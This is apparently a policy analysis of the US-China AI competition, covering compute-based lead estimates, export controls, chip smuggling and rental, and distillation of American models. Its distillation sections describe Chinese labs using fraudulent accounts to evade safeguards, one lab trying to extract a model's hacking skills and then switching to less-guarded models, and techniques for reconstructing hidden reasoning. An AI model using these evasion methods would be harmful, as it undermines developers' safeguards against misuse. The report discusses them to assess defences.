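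IFP also estimated a 13-month lead for a ratio of 16 to 1, but it based this on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with compute. The 13-fold growth is therefore the value that makes the formula match IFP's estimate, and it needs a separate check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* gives an estimate that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, or grow 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of nearly 12-fold a year and a lead of between 13 and 14 months. However, doubling times for algorithmic efficiency anywhere from five to 14 months are plausible, and across that range a 16 to 1 ratio gives a lead of 11 to 17 months.

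Growth may also slow soon. Laboratories have increased their training compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, and they can't do so forever. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew only that fast, effective compute would grow about seven-fold a year.

| Compute ratio | Lead if effective compute grows 13-fold a year | Lead if it grows 7-fold |
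|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 to 1 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 8 to 1 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 17 months |

Slower growth makes the lead longer because a follower needs more time to make up the same ratio. The capability gap between the two sides' models on a given day depends on the ratio, so it would be the same in either column.

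The formula makes three strong assumptions: both sides have equally good algorithms, their compute grows at the same rate, and the ratio describes the compute used to develop the best models. The second assumption may understate the leader's advantage. IFP forecast that China's compute would grow by a factor of 1.9 from 2026 to 2027, compared with 2.5 for the world's chip sales, and the November rule will probably slow China's growth further.

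The third assumption matters more, because individual laboratories train models, not countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pointed out in 2025 that both countries divide their chips among many companies, and that the compute in a single project is the relevant measure. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That ratio gives a six-month lead under the formula.

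This is very close to the lag that Epoch AI and others observe, and it complicates IFP's account of the figures. IFP starts from 13 months, sees a lag of about 6.5, and attributes the difference to distillation. Halving the lead is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio, which is why 80,000 Hours can describe distillation as worth four times as many chips. But if 3.5 to 1 is the right ratio, compute alone explains the lag, without any contribution from distillation. The ratio depends a great deal on which laboratories one compares. AI Futures Project's figures gave OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and ratios of 5 or 10 to 1 would mean lags of about eight or 11 months.

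### Electricity, talent, data and money

Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Whether talent and energy can make up for weaker chips depends on which input is scarce.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Heffernan says it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity in 2025. He concludes that energy will decide the contest, since Huawei can make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together and feeding them more power. But he also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. If he is right, China is short of chips, and more power stations won't help until it has more of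 them.

China needs relatively little electricity to run the AI chips it has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all 4.6 million of China's H100-equivalents would need about 10 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. Electricity could therefore narrow the gap in computing power, mainly by leaving American chips without power.

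*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference. But many of them work in America. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for testing ideas. The United States depends on researchers of Chinese origin, who made up 35.7 percent of its top AI researchers in 2025. Driving them away would weaken American laboratories and strengthen Chinese ones, though probably over years rather than months.

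Data is the weakest of China's supposed advantages. Surveillance footage and shopping records do little to help train a model to write software or prove theorems. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the content on the web, and China's large platforms don't share their data with outsiders or each other, so Chinese and American laboratories begin with much the same text. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, accounted for 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to fall to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share used by later stages rises from 5 to 55 percent. These later stages need specialised exercises with answers a computer can check, and China's industry for making them is young.

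China is clearly behind in capital. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's main companies. The revenue gap is just as large. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that limited access to compute and capital constrained China's AI industry.

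The Chinese state could provide more money, but the money would buy less computing power than it does in America. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, recently sold for $2.8 million in China. Huawei's chips are better value, but there aren't enough of them. So a shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese progress now, and a shortage of memory limits the supply of chips. American companies are also short of chips, though they have far more of them, and electricity may constrain them next.

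### Aschenbrenner's forecast about 7-nanometre chips

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could compete with 7-nanometre chips if it built enough of them and supplied the power. He estimated that their performance per dollar was two to three times worse than that of Nvidia's chips, and this has held up fairly well. Epoch AI now calculates that Huawei's Ascend 950 is 3.4 times worse than Nvidia's B300 on this measure, assuming that Huawei charges about $20,000 for it. The two chips are about equal in memory speed per dollar.

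Aschenbrenner has been wrong about quantity so far. SMIC's low yields and the shortage of HBM have kept Huawei below 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and fast construction has not helped much. Horinger is large, but it has only 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Aschenbrenner's forecast failed partly because Washington acted to prevent it from coming true, banning the sale of HBM to China six months after his essay.

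Whether China has enough chips also depends on what it needs them for. It already has enough compute to train very good models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the frontier-grade compute China rents, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, is by itself roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If superintelligence needs a fixed amount of compute, China could reach that amount a few years late with its own chips. Matching the number of copies of their models that American companies can run is much harder, because that number keeps rising.

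China's top laboratories have mostly built their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, so the success of those models doesn't settle the question in Aschenbrenner's favour. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a training run. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. A strong V5 would show that 7-nanometre chips are good enough to train a model near the frontier. How many such models China can train and run would still depend mostly on how much usable memory CXMT can make.

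## Export controls: how they work, where they leak and whether they backfire

The United States restricts sales to China of finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and the machines that make both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American designs, software or machinery, so BIS also claims authority over many products that foreign companies make abroad, including the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

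### How a licence decision works

BIS scores chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100. An exporter needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to China, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China.

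Until 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused applications to export advanced chips, a policy known as presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include Nvidia's H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

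The exporter has to certify that no American customer will wait longer for chips as a result, and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to list anyone in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who would use the chips remotely.

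Applications that meet these conditions still need approval, so a lot depends on the officials who review them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

### Chips redesigned to fit under the threshold

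The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, according to BusinessLive's *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (2023). These did AI calculations about as fast as the banned originals but exchanged data more slowly. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, an AI chip specialist at the research organisation RAND, says that errors in the 2022 specifications allowed the redesigned chips and that those chips enabled DeepSeek's rise.

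BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 so that slower connections no longer exempted a powerful chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which gave up most of the H100's computing power but kept fast memory. The Trump administration banned the H20 in spring 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

To stop this cycle, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed limits that stay just ahead of what China can mass-produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Nvidia could still design chips to fit under such a limit, but they would give China little that it lacked. But to set the limit, BIS would need to know how many good chips China can make, and even specialists disagree about that.

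### Three million dies from Taiwan

The most damaging single failure involved TSMC, which American rules bar from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. Heim reports that Huawei still obtained about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) from TSMC's 7-nanometre process by ordering them through another Chinese company, and that TSMC failed to carry out basic checks on that customer.

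Heim estimates that these dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk that all the Chinese-made chips in China were equivalent to about 900,000 H100s in early 2026. Some of those chips probably contain TSMC dies, in which case China's factories have contributed less than that total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chip factories now have to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless BIS trusts its designer or the factory can show that it doesn't need one. A further rule in November 2026 gave factories fewer ways to show this.

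Slow rule-making has also helped China. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that banned high-bandwidth memory and restricted more kinds of chipmaking machines. News of the memory ban had leaked in July, which gave Chinese companies five months to build up their stockpiles. Heim also describes blacklisted Chinese companies building bridges to neighbouring facilities that were not blacklisted and could still receive advanced machines.

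### The H200: approved in Washington, held up by Beijing

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. He said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nearly a third of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei got from TSMC.

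Few of the H200 chips arrived. Khaleej Times reported in *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) that in May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips but had received none, because they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries in August and said that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

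AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. It also reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Even at $20,000 a chip, a low price, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000. Most of the Hong Kong stock was therefore either unsold or outside that quarter's sales.

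Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It also worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, and the US government's fee on the chips added to this worry. To collect the fee legally, the government charges it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, so they have to pass through America on their way from Taiwan to China.

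### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a country where the seller needs no licence, then send them on to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $600,000, that would be roughly 33,000 to 67,000 chips.

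Estimates of China's total stock of smuggled chips range from 450,000 to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If these estimates are right, the Supermicro case accounts for only a small part of the trade. But Chinese buyers still pay more than four times the usual price for Nvidia's chips, which shows that smuggling falls far short of meeting demand.

American enforcement has been slow. In 2024, investigators began looking at whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. The department had added nobody to the blacklist since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed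 says it operates lawfully, and Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any chips.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). They could have done this without smuggling any chips, because until November 2026 American law generally let Chinese companies rent them abroad.

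### Renting chips abroad

A company in Beijing can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, without any chip entering China. BIS used to treat this as a service outside its authority, because the data centre didn't ship any hardware, software or technology to the customer. Rented chips make up roughly a quarter of China's AI compute, according to figures from the Institute for Progress.

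In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips to such data centres with a worldwide licence requirement, the AI diffusion rule. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia attacked the rule as an overreach that would squander America's lead. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for 18 months. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore during that time.

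In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented computing, but the Senate has not passed it. BIS issued a rule anyway, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre they know provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

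This is far stricter than Nvidia's own requirement from earlier in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data centres that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could meet that requirement and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new threshold.

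A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of 20 places. BIS adds up the chips in separate data centres if they work together as one, as they would have to for a large training run. But copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company could still split up its chips to run models, if not to train them.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. A court might strike down part of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

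### What the new rule has done to Chinese release schedules

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule took effect only on the 19th, so it can't be the main reason Z.ai missed a November date. The same person partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation.

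The evidence from Moonshot is more specific, though it is still a forecast from an anonymous source. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 could then slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe, but large data centres there need licences too.

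Moonshot's estimate is plausible. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, it grows about 3.6-fold in six months, so a six-month delay is equivalent to losing about 72 percent of one's compute. A company that trains mostly abroad could well lose that much. By the same formula, losing the quarter of its compute that it rents would delay China as a whole by only about six weeks.

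The rule will probably hurt some companies much more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

Anthropic predicts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off access to smuggled and rented chips and stopping distillation. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires 13 times the rival's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 169 times. A 12-month lead looks possible, but a 24-month lead would require either much slower growth or a compute advantage much larger than any published estimate of the gap between the two countries' laboratories.

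### Chips for the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian states that want to host American AI chips. They have capital and energy, while American companies may soon run short of electricity for their data centres. If American companies operate the chips, a data centre in the Gulf adds to the American side's compute.

The exports known so far are small. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, to the two countries, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. That is probably less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute. The lawmakers objected to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

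The risk grows with the size of the data centres. A Gulf government could let Chinese companies use the chips, or threaten to seize them in a dispute with Washington. An American company that runs a frontier model there must also keep a copy of the weights in a building it may not fully control. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for exports to the UAE unless every organisation involved is pre-approved (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Pre-approval can keep out suspicious buyers, but it can't stop the host government from changing its mind after the chips arrive.

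Refusing to sell also has a drawback if the Gulf states buy Chinese chips instead. For now that threat is weak, because Huawei can't make enough chips for China. It would become more serious if Huawei had hundreds of thousands of chips to spare.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have, which speeds up China's move to self-sufficiency while American companies lose revenue. Trump made much the same case for selling the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years, and he has an obvious interest in it. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, which supplied 13 percent of its revenue, and Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion for 2026.

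Some evidence supports this. In 2023, the Chinese internet company Baidu placed a large order for Huawei's chips. One source told Reuters that Baidu placed the order before that year's tighter curbs because it expected to lose access to Nvidia. Even the threat of controls can therefore help a Chinese supplier.

Lost revenue matters less while chips are scarce, because other customers would buy much of what Nvidia doesn't sell to China. The January 2026 rule allows exports only if they don't delay American orders.

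Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the 2022 controls. Beijing did launch its national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 strategy in 2015, but the controls could still have led it to spend more and move faster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since it competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and with other buyers for chips.

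In a December 2025 letter, Moolenaar argued that Huawei's recent gains came from illegally procured foreign parts and that its next chip would be a step backwards because it would depend on Chinese factories (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). His prediction was right by BIS's measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Ascend 950DT has a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the older 910C, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Huawei may still gain overall, since smaller chips are easier to make in quantity.

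China's total compute is a better test of the backfire argument than the share it produces domestically. Controls backfire only if China eventually has more compute than it would have had without them. If Chinese chips take over the home market but total compute falls well below what imports would have allowed, the controls are working.

Chinese chipmakers are currently short of memory and working chips rather than customers, so extra demand can't increase their output by much. The backfire argument is therefore weaker against controls on chipmaking machines, which limit supply directly, than against controls on chips. If Chinese investment in older kinds of chips, which Washington left mostly alone, grew just as fast after 2022 as investment in the restricted kinds, the controls probably didn't drive the growth.

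The H200 sales could have tested Trump's theory. If Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's chips freely and cancelled orders from Huawei, that would have supported it. But Beijing rationed the imports, so the sales didn't settle the question. The rationing suggests that Beijing would protect Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did, though the earlier controls may have made it this determined by showing how dangerous dependence was.

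Better evidence may come in 2027. Triolo calls it a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs, which they failed to do for DeepSeek in 2025. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the real benchmark will be how well Chinese companies' models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Chan expects the controls to widen the American lead in the near term and to make China less vulnerable to them over time. If he is right, the case for controls depends on when superintelligence arrives. The help they would give Huawei in the 2030s should worry someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 much more than someone who expects it by 2029.

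## Copying from the leader: distillation and fast following

Chinese laboratories have stayed within about seven months of the frontier with far less compute than their American rivals, partly because a follower can learn from models the leader has already paid to develop.

### Why following is cheaper

American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods. A developer gives its model a problem, such as a program to fix, lets it try many times, and adjusts the weights to make the approaches that worked more likely. This is very wasteful on hard problems, where a model may succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. Even when it succeeds, the developer learns only that the whole attempt worked, not which steps mattered.

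A follower can skip most of the search. It gives the leader's finished model the same problem, records the worked solution and trains its own model to predict that solution word by word. This method is ordinary. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that researchers favour methods that produce large amounts of training data automatically.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. This shows that worked examples can transfer a lot of skill cheaply, but not that a company can copy a rival's frontier model, because DeepSeek owned the larger model and could read all of its reasoning, which American companies try to hide from outsiders. The small model also started from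 a low score, and tripling that is much easier than gaining the last few points that separate a good model from the best.

How well distillation works also depends on the size of the student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several students of DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, against 79.8 for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. The smallest student scored 33.8 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, where guessing would score 25. So a follower still needs enough chips to train a large student, though distillation lets it get more out of the compute it has.

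Some practitioners think people exaggerate what distillation can do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models itself, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large improvements come from the model's own reinforcement learning. A student model that has only seen a better model's solutions hasn't learned to recover from mistakes the better model never makes, so it has to practise on its own attempts.

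But a good starting point can help a follower a great deal. If copying raises its model's success rate on some kind of problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the follower's own reinforcement learning needs ten attempts per success on average instead of 1,000. The follower still has to build the machinery for reinforcement learning, but running it costs much less.

### The evidence of scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures for five companies.

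| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million messages, which the Hindustan Times reports as more than 180 million in five months. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies used resellers and thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba accounts for four fifths of the total, but the periods differ so much that the table doesn't reliably show who copied most. DeepSeek's daily rate in those two weeks of July was about half Alibaba's average.

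Only some of the exchanges became training data. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its Kimi model's, keeping at least some of them for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to tidy up material it had already collected. But Anthropic may have missed some copying, because it could count only exchanges with its own models that it detected and could trace to a particular company. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from middlemen, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a resale service for American models.

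Even an exact count wouldn't show how much the companies learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February very mixed, partly because developers use a lot of model output for routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and only it can see its own logs, but there is other evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that Chinese companies had built software to collect answers from American models automatically. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters findings, adds that Beijing encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into factories. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details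 Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese academics have also found signs that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence, since the web is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, which also covered its use of restricted chips, "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan. But when American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property. The Communist Party's theory magazine, *Qiushi*, also defended the practice in August. Tom's Hardware reports that several of the companies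 deny that distillation explains their progress, which is a narrower claim than denying that they do it.

Distillation itself is legal, and the American complaint is about fraud, breach of contract and possibly intellectual property. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated books. Few Chinese researchers see anything unethical in training on American models, given that the American companies took much of their data from the internet without paying for it.

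### Closing the tap

American companies now look for clusters of accounts that behave like resale networks, ban them, and ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. They also use classifiers, models that flag requests typical of distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. The two companies and Google share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

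Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

Cutting 190 million exchanges by 90 percent would still leave 19 million, more than Anthropic complained about in February. Cutting them by 99 percent would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The real loss to distillers may be larger than these counts suggest, because each exchange is less useful without the reasoning. It may also be smaller, because Anthropic can't count the distillers who have learned to pass for ordinary customers. The company expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

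Hiding a model's reasoning works best when the reasoning is most of what a copier wants, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. It protects programming less well because, as ChinaTalk explains, a customer who uses Claude to write software has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A follower can record those actions, check the code by running it, and use the results as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk also cites research in which models learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

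Distillers can also switch to whichever company has the weakest defences. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Each company pays for its own defences, but its lead also depends on how well its competitors protect their models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to help develop common safeguards and to assure companies that sharing information about distillers won't break antitrust law.

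### Is distillation worth six and a half months?

The most influential estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which expected a compute ratio of 16 to 1 to produce a lag of 13 months. It observed a lag of about 6.5 months and attributed the whole difference to distillation. Evidence on the size of this effect is scarce, and the Institute relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. In August 2026 IFP published a figure of about seven months, which it credits to "a US industry estimate". American AI companies have an interest in a high number. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation improves a follower's compute efficiency several-fold. If that means three to five times, and effective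 compute grows 13-fold a year, distillation is worth five to seven and a half months. But Epoch AI also relied partly on the R1 experiments, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

The 13-month figure is the weak point in IFP's calculation. A smaller compute ratio or a longer true lag leaves less for distillation to explain. The table uses the same 13-fold growth throughout.

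| Compute ratio | Lag from compute alone | Actual lag | Months left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 8.5 months | 4.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 months | 6.5 months | 4.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 months | 8 months | 3 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 6 months | 6.5 months | None |

The 8.5 months in the second row comes from ChinaTalk, which adds two months to the usual lag because American companies wait longer to release their best models. IFP's own August report supplies the ratio and lag in the fourth row. The last row uses Parrack's estimate of the gap between a single American laboratory and a single Chinese one. Slower growth in effective compute would instead lengthen the implied lag. At seven-fold growth a year, a ratio of 16 to 1 implies a lag of 17 months, which leaves more than ten months to explain.

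A contribution of three to six months fits most of these assumptions, but zero is still possible. Any such estimate also includes the effect of everything else that helps Chinese laboratories do well with few chips, such as their own ingenuity. Epoch AI doubts that ingenuity explains much, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute, and American laboratories have more compute and probably more of the best researchers.

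America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* offers another argument that copying has a large effect. Chinese models have trailed American ones by a few months since early 2025, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of copying explains such a steady lag better than independent work does. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the capability gap has changed little because the compute gap has changed little.

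If the new defences work and distillation is worth six months, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. But the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in the same autumn, so either change could explain a wider gap.

### Cheaper ideas, exercises and engineers

Distillation is only one way a follower can benefit from the leader's work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, training environments, espionage and returning researchers. They single out distillation because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

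Knowing that something works is valuable even without knowing how. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and published little about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, using perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of o1's compute speculative. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Followers don't have to repeat the leader's failed attempts, and they can commit to an expensive project more confident that it will succeed.

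Followers still have to do a lot of work themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results from the leader. Even a follower that understood a new American model perfectly on the day of its release would still need months to train its own.

Training environments, the exercises that reinforcement learning depends on, also get cheaper with time. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest ones, and some months later the sellers often offer them to more buyers at a much lower price. A company that waits can get much the same training for less and spend the savings on chips.

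Published papers and staff movement help both sides. American laboratories read Chinese papers and recruit Chinese researchers, and Epoch AI doubts that these exchanges favour the follower by enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. American open-weight models once gave Chinese developers much to build on, but Chinese companies now lead in open models, and American developers have begun to learn from them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that used Moonshot's Kimi to develop its own model, Inkling. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid comparable use of their models' answers.

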